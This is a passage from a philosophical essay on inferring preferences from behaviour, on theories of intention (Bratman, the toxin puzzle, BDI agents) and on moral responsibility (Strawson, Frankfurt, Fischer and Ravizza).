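| Weighs it exactly the wrong way round | To be wet, with her hands full |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
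| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the 30 per cent rule regardless of reward | Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 |

Any reward function $R$ is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. This has serious consequences for a would-be helper. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible, and the helper cannot rule out that reward function from her behaviour.

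A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the lower rows of the table, though nobody would take them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting planner and reward will also produce the policy if we add one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the last three rows, so those explanations are about as simple as possible.

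Simplicity also fails to rule out the reversed walker in the second row, but for a different reason. Her explanation is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The two signs cancel, as they did for Davidson's stranger who was always wrong about the weather, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite, and a helper who chose the wrong one would hide her umbrella on wet days.

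These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are enormously long. The proofs apply to what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, in which a short program can express operations such as reversing a sign, and this restriction is hard to object to.

They also think that the sensible explanation is more complex than those in the last three rows, but they argue for this without proving it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify how strong the effect was for each person, and why it was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if they are wrong about the complexity, simplicity would at best not rule out the sensible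 explanation, and the reversed one would still be just as simple.

### Which assumptions narrow the choice

Since behaviour and simplicity are not enough, an observer has to assume something about how people plan or what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People interpret one another all the time and often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

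Much work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a)\propto e^{V(a)}$$

If carrying the umbrella is worth 7 and going without is worth 6, the walker is *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely to carry it as to go without. Her lapses are then useful evidence, because the rarer they are, the more the umbrella must matter to her. This rules out the reversed walker, who would mostly choose badly by her own standard.

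Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman have shown that the assumption of random noise can mislead, because people's mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a woman sets her alarm every night so that she can run before work, and sleeps through it four mornings in five. An observer who assumes noise will conclude that sleep is worth about 1.4 more to her than running, since she sleeps in four times as often as she runs and $e^{1.4}$ is about 4. Evans and his colleagues' program instead allows for specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the next few minutes, and infers the bias and the preference together. It can then infer that she wants to run and is bad at getting up, but only if someone has decided in advance that this pattern counts as a bias.

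Another proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking power in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to carry out and that it assumes people aim for roughly what evolution selects for, which they don't.

A follower of Lewis might say that part of the problem is only verbal. If the walker reliably acts to avoid getting wet, then she is averse to getting wet, whatever sign we write in front of the number, because that is what aversion is. This rules out the reversed explanations, though Armstrong and Mindermann could accept it and still say that it adds an assumption about her planner. It does not rule out the explanation in the third row of the table, since if she wants to do exactly what she does, she is a perfect maximiser. To exclude that explanation, we need an assumption about what people can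 sensibly want, which is the part of Lewis's charity that Hume would have resisted.

Interpreters do not agree on those assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who shares Savage's view will correct for the Allais choices before working out what someone wants, while one who shares Buchak's will leave them uncorrected and infer that the person is cautious about risk.

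## From 1957: what intention adds to belief and desire

Two observers could agree about everything a person believes and wants and still disagree about what she intends. For example, a man drilling on a Sunday morning may intend to put up a shelf or to wake his neighbour, and we cannot tell which from the expected utility of drilling. Some philosophers think intention is a further state of mind that expected utility theory leaves out. Others think we can find it in how a person's beliefs and desires are connected.

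### One act under several descriptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that one act fits many descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. Suppose the man's drill goes through an electric cable in the wall. He is drilling a hole, putting up a shelf and cutting a cable, all with the same movements. To find out which of these he is doing intentionally, Anscombe would ask him "Why are you doing that?", meaning what his reason is. He can answer that he is drilling to put up a shelf, but if we ask why he is cutting the cable, he will say he didn't know he was, so he is not cutting it intentionally. Savage's theory can't make this distinction, because it identifies an act with its row of outcomes, however the act is described.

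People can also do things intentionally without intending them. In a case adapted from Anscombe, a man is hired to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. In ordinary speech, "intentionally" can cover a side effect that someone knowingly accepts. A court or a critic may therefore get different answers when asking whether he poisoned them intentionally and whether he intended to.

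Anscombe also thought that someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the bottom ones will be legible. If all ten are legible, he has made them intentionally, though he did not know that he was succeeding. His credence in success may have been low, so we cannot equate what he intends with what he expects.

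### Reasons as causes

In 1963, some years after his experiments on utility, Davidson asked how a reason explains an act. He took a reason to be a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. But a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the bakery's mechanic wanted his free hour and would also have been glad to save his employer the price of a brake line. Passing the van served both wishes. If he passed it only for the free hour, Davidson would say that the wish for a free hour caused him to do it and the wish to save money did not. Both wishes add to the expected utility of passing the van, so we cannot tell from the calculation which one moved him.

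A person's belief and desire can cause him to do something without his doing it intentionally. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief caused him to drop his companion, but he did not drop him intentionally. Letting go might even have had the highest expected utility given his own credences and utilities. An observer who knew these and saw him let go could easily conclude that he had chosen to.

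Defenders of the causal theory must explain what it is for a desire to cause an act in the right way. They cannot rule out intermediate steps, because nerve signals come between any decision and the movement that follows. One proposal is that in the ordinary case the person's attitudes guide the movement. A climber who had decided to let go of the rope would have shaken it free if it had caught on his glove, whereas the terrified climber would have been relieved. Other philosophers, including Anscombe, thought the problem hopeless.

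Davidson's first account also did not cover intentions for the future. A woman may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no act yet for her reasons to cause. Some followers of Anscombe reply that she is already on her way to writing it, and that intending is just an early stage of acting. This view is hard to apply to an intention like that of blinking at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. By 1978 Davidson had accepted that intention is a state of mind, which he identified with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

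### Bratman's planning theory

Michael Bratman objected that people can decide between options they judge equally good. Suppose a woman has to take a train on Friday and judges the 9:05 and the 9:20 equally good. If intending to take a train means judging it better than the alternatives, she cannot intend to take either. If it means judging it no worse, she already intends to take both. Expected utility theory permits either train, so she still has to pick one.

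Bratman (1987) proposed that intentions are parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. On Monday the woman decides on the 9:05. This settles the question, so she stops comparing trains. Her decision also resists reconsideration, so she will not start again on Wednesday unless something relevant changes, and it guides her further planning. She has to work out how to reach the station, so she books a taxi for 8:30, and she turns down an invitation to breakfast at nine. On Monday morning she wanted to catch each train equally, so her desire to catch the 9:05 does not by itself explain why she booked that taxi.

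According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman gave a practical reason for having intentions. People often have to act when they have no time to think or are likely to think badly. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their later selves. They do this better if their intentions are stable, consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and followed by intentions to take the necessary means.

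It is harder to say what force an intention has once someone has formed it. Bratman denied that an intention gives someone an extra reason to act, because then a foolish decision could help to justify itself. Someone who irrationally decided to drive home drunk would then have a new reason to do it. But if the decision gives no reason, it is unclear why anyone should stick to it when acting differently would be better. Bratman first answered that the habit of sticking to plans has better results in the long run. Critics objected that this answer seems to recommend a habit of sometimes acting irrationally.

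He later adopted a weaker requirement, that it is irrational to combine intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending the means. The woman can avoid that combination by booking the taxi or by giving up her trip. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny reject even this requirement and hold that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another.

### The two bombers

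In Bratman's best-known example, two bomber pilots both want to help win a war. The terror bomber plans to kill children in enemy territory to frighten the population into giving up. The strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. They expect the same number of deaths and may regret them equally, but only the terror bomber intends to kill the children. Bratman finds the difference in three roles that the deaths play in the terror bomber's planning.

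| Role of an intention | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| It sets problems to solve | He must work out how to kill the children, such as when they will be at school | He only has to work out how to hit the factory |
| It rules out conflicting plans | He rejects a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school | He can order the troop movement |
| It guides what he does | If the children move, he changes his target | If the children move, he still flies to the factory |

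An interpreter who saw only the two raids could not tell the pilots apart. She would need to see them plan, or see how they responded when something changed.

### Can beliefs and desires do the same work?

A reductionist, who holds that intentions consist only of beliefs and desires, can also distinguish the pilots. The terror bomber wants the children dead because he believes that their deaths will break the enemy's morale, a belief the strategic bomber doesn't share. Suppose each pilot assigns a utility of 100 to winning and −30 to the deaths, and puts the chance of winning at 0.6 if the raid works as he expects and 0 otherwise. The raid then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 for both. If the school turned out to be empty, the raid would have a utility of 60 for the strategic bomber and 0 for the terror bomber. The pilots therefore have different causal beliefs, even though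 their expected utilities are equal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, among others, later based definitions of intention on comparisons of this kind.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends reductionism against a list of facts that critics say pairs of desires and beliefs cannot explain, including Bratman's point that intentions control conduct and Kieran Setiya's that people choose the reasons on which they act. Some of Bratman's other evidence also has a plausible reductionist explanation. The woman with the train to catch may avoid reopening the question because thinking takes effort and she believes she has already thought enough. Once she has booked the taxi, the 9:05 is the more convenient train. The hardest moment to explain is just after she decides, when she has booked nothing and likes both trains as much as before. The reductionist needs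 to identify a belief or desire that has changed by then. It could be a belief that she will catch the 9:05, but she seems to believe that because she has decided to catch it.

Another of Bratman's own cases gives the reductionist some help. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. If she hits one, she does so intentionally. Her strategy is not irrational, but intending to hit each target would have made her intentions inconsistent with her beliefs. Bratman concludes that she did not intend to hit either target. She intended to try, and a "guiding desire" to hit each target directed her movements.

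Hugh McCann objected that this adds extra states that look very much like intentions. He would say that she intended to hit each target, and that the rule of consistency has exceptions. If Bratman is right, a desire can direct a complicated action without an intention to achieve its goal, and a reductionist may ask why desires could not do this more often. The reductionist would still have to explain the planning for Friday, which involves more than directing movements.

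### The toxin puzzle

In a thought experiment from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka argued that she will find it very hard to get the money.

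If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she does not intend to drink. So she decides that she had better really drink, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will be in her account or it won't, and drinking will make no difference. She then cannot see why she would drink, so she again lacks the intention. The contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink. She looks for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, as in Newcomb's problem, but finds none.

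Kavka concluded that people have only partial control over forming an intention. If forming one meant giving oneself a command, the person offered the million dollars could give it at midnight. But Kavka thought that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The offer gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she is in much the same position as someone offered money to believe what she knows is false.

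A decision theorist who listed "intend to drink" among the agent's acts in a decision table would give it the highest expected utility and miss the difficulty of the toxin puzzle. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) used a mathematical model to find the agent's best course of action, but judged that action irrational.

The reductionist's explanation is simple. She knows that drinking would satisfy none of her desires, so she lacks the beliefs and desires that would make up the intention. The question is harder for the planning theory. If stable intentions are worth having because they help people get what they want, she would benefit from a habit of keeping to her intentions that was stable enough to last from midnight to the afternoon. Yet a sensible habit lets people reconsider when they find that an act has drawbacks and no benefits, and she knows tonight that she will find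 this tomorrow.

### Ulysses and three ways of following a plan

Ulysses also has to choose now while thinking about what he will do later. Hearing the sirens and sailing home freely is worth 10 to him. Sailing home tied to the mast is worth 8, because it is humiliating, and staying on the sirens' island is worth 0. He knows that if he hears the song unbound, he will want to stay.

As with the car buyer and her dealer, a naive chooser takes whichever path looks best now, while a sophisticated one first predicts what she will do at each later stage. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defended a third approach, resolute choice. In suitable cases, a resolute chooser keeps to the plan she judged best at the start, even if she would choose differently when considering a later step by itself. In the table, a day's illness is as bad for the woman as losing $10,000.

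| | Ulysses | The woman with the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sails unbound, expecting 10, and gets 0 | Expects to intend tonight and change her mind tomorrow, and gets nothing |
| Sophisticated | Has himself tied to the mast and gets 8 | Foresees that she won't drink, so cannot intend to, and gets nothing |
| Resolute | Has himself tied to the mast and gets 8 | Intends to drink and does, which is worth $990,000 |

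Resolution does not help Ulysses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions he does not meet, because the song will change his attitudes. The woman is a better candidate for resolution because her attitudes to money and illness stay the same.

Defenders of resolute choice usually have other cases in mind, because they want to defend people who violate independence, such as the risk-averse person who would pay not to hear news about the winning ticket. If she is resolute, she can listen and still take the certain $2400, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the news.

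The encyclopedia objects that it is hard to understand what it would mean for someone to choose against her own all-things-considered preferences. If she cares about keeping her commitments, the description of the outcomes should include that, and she may then prefer to drink the toxin. Kavka had ruled this out by stipulating that she takes no pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. Alternatively, defenders of resolute choice may mean that she is not really free to choose again in the afternoon. In that case she makes only one choice, at midnight, and the puzzle has changed, because the billionaire left her free to change her mind.

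The sophisticated chooser predicts her own future choices as she would any other part of the world, while the resolute chooser treats them as already settled. Bratman's intentions lie somewhere between the two, since an agent who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it but still can.

### Programs with intentions

Computer scientists took up the planning theory because they needed machines that could keep to a plan without following it blindly. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) opens with a household robot. Its owner asks for a beer and the robot agrees, but it never brings one, explaining that it decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed. The owner asks again, then tells the robot not to bother, but it brings the beer anyway.

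Cohen and Levesque wanted to state exactly when an agent may give up a goal. They call a goal persistent if the agent believes it has not yet achieved the goal, and will not drop it until it believes that it has achieved it or never will. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it lapses, as when a robot is fetching a beer and its owner no longer wants it. An agent intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of doing it while believing that it is about to do it. The last condition excludes an agent that is committed only to the thing happening somehow, perhaps by accident. The definition is reductionist because it builds intention out of beliefs, goals and the conditions for keeping them.

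Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, sided with Bratman and made intention a basic term alongside belief and desire (hence "BDI"). They represent the ways the world might be, as far as the agent knows, as a set of trees in which each fork is a choice of action. The agent's goals correspond to some branches of these trees, and its intentions to those goal branches it has committed itself to trying to follow. The agent must believe that what it intends is possible, but it need not believe that it will succeed.

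They then define three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent gives up when success is no longer among its goals. For an outcome φ, the rule for the single-minded agent is

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\supset\text{inevitable}\big[\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\ \text{U}\ \big(\text{BEL}(\varphi)\lor\neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi)\big)\big]$$

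Here ◇φ means that φ is eventually true, "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one, ⊃ means "if … then", and U means "until". If the robot is single-minded about the beer, it will keep trying until it believes the beer has arrived or stops believing it can get one, even if it is told not to bother. An open-minded robot would stop when told, provided it wants beer for its owner only while he wants it.

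The logic also lets an agent intend something without intending its side effects. A patient may intend to have a tooth filled, believe that pain always comes with a filling, and not intend the pain. The logic can describe the strategic bomber in the same way. But it also allows a patient to intend both the filling and the pain, so an observer cannot use it to discover which side effects someone intends. Oddly, as Rao and Georgeff acknowledge, it also implies that every agent intends every logical truth.

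*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) makes the link with decision theory explicit. It starts with an ordinary decision tree and puts the probabilities into the agent's beliefs and the payoffs into its desires. The best course of action, by expected utility or some other rule, becomes the agent's intention. At that moment, the intention adds nothing to what we could calculate from the beliefs and desires. It becomes useful afterwards if the world changes faster than the agent can calculate.

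Their example is an air traffic management system they were testing at Sydney airport. It has to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while the wind keeps changing. Recalculating the whole landing sequence after every change could take so long that the answer would be out of date, but if the system never recalculated, it might follow a sequence that no longer worked. So it stores the sequence it has chosen and reconsiders only when something significant happens. This works only if it can detect a significant change quickly, without doing the full calculation. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would not need a stored sequence for this purpose, though it might still need one to break ties or to let others know what to expect.

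To have an intention in this sense, a program must keep a record of the course of action it has chosen, separate from its information about the world and its objectives. This record must direct what the program does next and remain until some condition for dropping it is met. A variable labelled "intention" would not count if no other part of the program used it. A chess program that worked out the best move from scratch each turn and remembered nothing would also lack an intention, even if it maximised expected utility every time. Daniel Dennett could still say that it intends to win, since his test is whether that description predicts its moves.

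The definition may also be too broad. Suppose a program faces the billionaire's offer, and its programmer has it add "drink the toxin" to its goals and intentions at midnight and delete both entries in the morning. The program would meet Rao and Georgeff's conditions for an open-minded agent, because it would keep the intention exactly as long as the goal. Kavka would deny that it ever intended to drink, since it was always going to change its mind. To exclude such a program, the definition would need a rule against adopting a goal merely because having it brings a reward.

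## From 1962: what makes a choice the agent's own

We may hesitate to blame an agent who is four years old, or whose intention came from a hypnotist, even if she has consistent preferences, forms an intention and carries it out. Since the 1960s, philosophers have tried to work out what else has to be true of an agent for a choice to count as her own.

### Resentment and excuse

In the early and middle twentieth century, some philosophers justified blame by its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart held that someone is responsible for an act if he would have refrained from it, given a motive to do so. The bakery's mechanic passes this test easily. Passing the van was worth 9.5 to him and staying was worth 9, so any penalty of more than half a unit that he was certain to receive would have kept him at work. If Smart was right, an observer who knows someone's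 credences and utilities has most of what she needs to judge his responsibility, because she can calculate whether blame would change what he does.

But blaming an innocent person can have good results too. P. F. Strawson also thought that such accounts neglected the feelings involved in blame. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he pointed out that we resent an injury much more if it came from malice or contempt than if it was an accident, even when it hurts just as much. He concluded that blame responds to the quality of a person's will, that is, to the goodwill, ill will or indifference her conduct expresses. Being prone to resentment means demanding a reasonable degree of regard from other people.

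An excuse shows that someone did not ignore this demand. The van's driver has an excuse because she had no reason to suspect the brakes. Young children and people with severe delusions have what Gary Watson called an exemption, because nobody can reasonably make the demand of them. Strawson thought we take an "objective attitude" to them and consider how to manage, treat or train them.

Credences and utilities help an observer judge excuses. They distinguish the driver, who thought brake failure very unlikely, from the mechanic, who knew of the danger and gave it little weight. They help much less with exemptions, because someone who is exempt, such as a four-year-old, may still choose quite consistently among sweets.

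Strawson also argued that we would have no reason to give up resentment if we learned that determinism is true, that is, that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In his view, determinism would not show that everyone who causes an injury is ignorant or deluded. Some readers take him to mean only that people could not give up resentment even if they tried. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* rejects that reading. Paul Russell has objected that determinism might still show that normal people lack some capacity that blame requires.

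### Jones and Black

One such capacity might be the ability to do otherwise. People often defend themselves by saying "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects these defences with the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

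Frankfurt began with a case in which a man named Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But suppose he would have given in to the threat, as any reasonable person would, and in fact acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thought Jones is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

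One might object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to do something, say, burn down a barn.

1. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, because he would rather not show his hand.
2. He watches for a sign. In the past, Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose this option, and never when he was about to choose the other.
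3. If there is no twitch, Black will step in. He might use a potion or hypnosis, or act directly on Jones's brain, to make Jones decide to burn the barn and do it.
4. Jones's face twitches. Black does nothing, and Jones burns the barn for reasons of his own.

Jones could not have avoided burning the barn, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had stayed at home.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, that Jones had a small alternative because he could have failed to give the sign. But if the sign is an involuntary twitch, it is hard to see how it could make him responsible. David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more serious difficulty. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then earlier causes determine his decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is to blame. If the sign does not guarantee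 his decision, he could still have decided against burning the barn.

Other philosophers have designed more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma. Frankfurt later answered that something can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about. In his view, a person escapes responsibility if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise, and Black had nothing to do with why Jones burned the barn. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) points out that someone can accept Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives and still think determinism rules out responsibility for another reason.

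Frankfurt's case is awkward for decision theory, which treats a choice as a selection from a set of options. Suppose that burning the barn is worth 8 to Jones and leaving it alone is worth 5. His decision table has two rows, but Black knows that only one is possible, because the barn will burn whatever Jones is inclined to do. If a preference is only a pattern of choices among available options, Jones revealed no preference by taking his only option, even though he plainly wanted to burn the barn.

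The natural solution is to use the options the agent believes he has. As Greenspan notes, the person in Frankfurt's examples does not know about the causes that would have had the same effect anyway. Jones's own table therefore describes his deliberation correctly, and an observer can infer from his choice that he preferred to burn the barn. But the observer also has to know that Jones acted because of this preference. If Black had hypnotised Jones just before he decided, Jones might have had the same table and done the same thing.

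### Desires about desires

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that a choice is someone's own if he wants to have the desire that moves him. A second-order volition is a desire of this kind, about which of one's desires should lead to action. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and will both take it. The willing addict endorses his craving, but the unwilling addict does not want it to move him, and Frankfurt describes him as "helplessly violated by his own desires".

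Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he counted children and non-human animals as wantons and denied that wantons are persons. Denying that an adult wanton is a person seems a bit stipulative. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) said that probably only human beings can step back from their own minds and approve or disapprove of them.

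The willing addict shows that this theory separates responsibility from freedom of the will. T. M. Scanlon explains that the addict is responsible for taking the drug because he acts freely, but he lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a decision-theoretic form in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). In Jeffrey's theory, people have desires about propositions. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, so a smoker can wish it were false.

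Suppose a smoker values smoking at 6, abstaining while she craves a cigarette at 4, and abstaining without the craving at 9. She has the craving now, so she prefers smoking. Without it, she would prefer abstaining and would get 9, so she would rather have that preference than her current one. If a pill would remove the craving, she should take it.

This works only because she minds the craving itself. If abstaining were worth 4 to her with or without the craving, the pill, by making her prefer abstaining, would lead her to an outcome she now ranks below smoking, and she should refuse it. Her second-order preference therefore seems to be an ordinary preference between more fully described outcomes. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that such preferences matter only to acts that change or maintain first-order ones. On this view, the smoker's second-order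 preference gives her a reason to take the pill, but no reason to put out her cigarette if there is no pill.

People sometimes care about a preference for its own sake. Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (2026) begins with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes but has not asked her husband to do them, because she thinks he should want to. In Ji's model, a choice has value both for its outcome and for revealing that the person prefers that outcome to every other feasible one. A related paper, *Preference over preferences*, defines preferring to have a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it, which might not capture what the wife wants.

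Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt's second-order desires are just more desires. If a smoker's craving can be alien to her, so can her wish to be rid of it, which she may have picked up from a nagging doctor. We could ask whether she wants to have that wish, then whether she wants to want that, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this regress by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson thought this arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then suggested that someone identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with it and has no tendency to change it. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress but doubts that they explain what makes someone a person.

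### Values and the two faces of responsibility

Watson proposed that a choice is someone's own when it comes from her values, meaning what she judges to be worth doing. She may strongly desire things she doesn't value at all. Expected utility theory gives each person a single utility function, so it does not separate her desires from her values. If we infer a smoker's utilities from how many cigarettes she smokes, we may measure the strength of her craving, even though she sees nothing good in smoking.

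People often act freely against their values, which is a difficulty for this view. Suppose the mechanic sincerely judged a stranger's safety more important than his free hour, but went home anyway. His decision was weak but still his own. Watson later accepted that people can freely do what they do not value most. One reply is to require only that a person be *able* to govern her conduct by her values, which is how Susan Wolf describes theories of this kind. The mechanic could have stayed at work, while an addict may be unable to resist the drug.

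Wolf raised a different objection by imagining JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be as cruel as his father and is happy to be so. JoJo's desires fit his values, and he wants to have those desires. Wolf argued that it may still be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She thought that tracing his conduct to his values establishes only a superficial kind of responsibility.

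Watson answered in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that this kind of responsibility is not superficial. JoJo's cruelty shows where he stands on important questions, which matters to anyone who has to deal with him. His conduct is therefore attributable to him. People may also hold him accountable only if he had a fair chance to learn to respect their demands.

Attributionists such as Scanlon and Angela Smith think that attributability is enough for blame. Some of them understand blame as a kind of moral protest, and JoJo's victims can surely protest without first learning how he was raised. Critics reply that this view makes blame too much like a low opinion of someone. David Shoemaker has suggested adding a third kind of responsibility, answerability, to attributability and accountability. On his account, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgements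 about what is worth doing, and accountability concerns her regard for others.

A person's utilities are useful evidence about attributability because they describe what she cares about, but they don't show whether she had a fair chance to care about anything else.

Similar questions arise about credences. The mechanic may have talked himself into thinking that the brake line had only a 5 per cent chance of failing. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that someone is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance resulted from something he did knowing that it was wrong. In Rosen's example, a surgeon fails to double-check a patient's records and orders the wrong type of blood. She is to blame only if she knew that it was wrong not to check, or if her ignorance of that resulted from an earlier wrong that she knew she was committing. By this standard, many wrongdoers would not be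 to blame.

In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto argues that philosophers have modelled responsibility for beliefs on accountability and neglected attributability. The mechanic's belief that the line would hold may reflect badly on him if he held it because it was convenient, even if he never knowingly did anything wrong in forming it.

### Responding to reasons

We need an account of ability that lets us say the mechanic could have stayed at work and the addict could not have resisted, without bringing back the requirement Frankfurt rejected. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered one in 1998. They distinguished the power to choose between alternatives from what they called guidance control, which a person has when she guides her own conduct, even if she could not have done anything else.

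Guidance control requires sensitivity to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza look for it in the mechanism, the process that actually led to the act, because Jones himself seems to lack it. Black would have made him burn the barn whatever reasons he had for leaving it alone. But Jones acted on his ordinary deliberation, which, without Black in the background, could have led him to leave the barn alone if he had seen a good reason to. A hypnotic suggestion would have produced the same act regardless of the reasons against it.

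Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be moderately responsive to reasons. It must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and must react to at least some reason to do otherwise. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, no one who ignored a good reason would ever be to blame. But responding to just any one reason isn't enough. A woman who would refuse to buy a basketball ticket for $1,000 but would buy it for $2,000 responds to one price as a reason not to buy, but too erratically for us to credit her with control.

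The mechanic probably meets this standard. He recognised danger as a reason to stay and replace the brake line, and by his own utilities he would have done so if he had thought the line's chance of failing was greater than 10 per cent.

Several critics ask why a mechanism must recognise reasons in a regular pattern but need not react to them in one. Fischer and Ravizza answer that a mechanism that reacts to one incentive to do otherwise can react to any. But suppose a man is so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only if it were on fire, and so he misses his daughter's wedding. The fact that he would run from a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. A defender might say that the fire would set off a different mechanism, but would then need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart. Other philosophers, including Michael McKenna and Dana Nelkin, prefer to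 ask whether the agent, rather than the mechanism, is responsive to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which roughly means coming to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame.

### Values that someone else installed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two worries about determinism. It may leave people without alternatives, and it may prevent them from being the sources of what they do. Frankfurt's case answers only the first worry. Philosophers usually argue for the second with stories about manipulation. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes these stories as a problem for Frankfurt, Wolf and Fischer.

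Alfred Mele imagines two women, Ann and Beth. Ann acquired her values in the ordinary way, while a team of neuroscientists gave Beth values and preferences identical to Ann's. Beth enthusiastically endorses her values when she reflects on them. If the women's credences also match, they will fill in every decision table with the same numbers. Yet Mele thinks only Ann governs herself.

If he is right, responsibility depends partly on a person's history, which is not part of her present credences and utilities. Fischer and Ravizza can say that Beth has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism she acts on. But the neuroscientists could presumably install the attitude of taking responsibility along with everything else.

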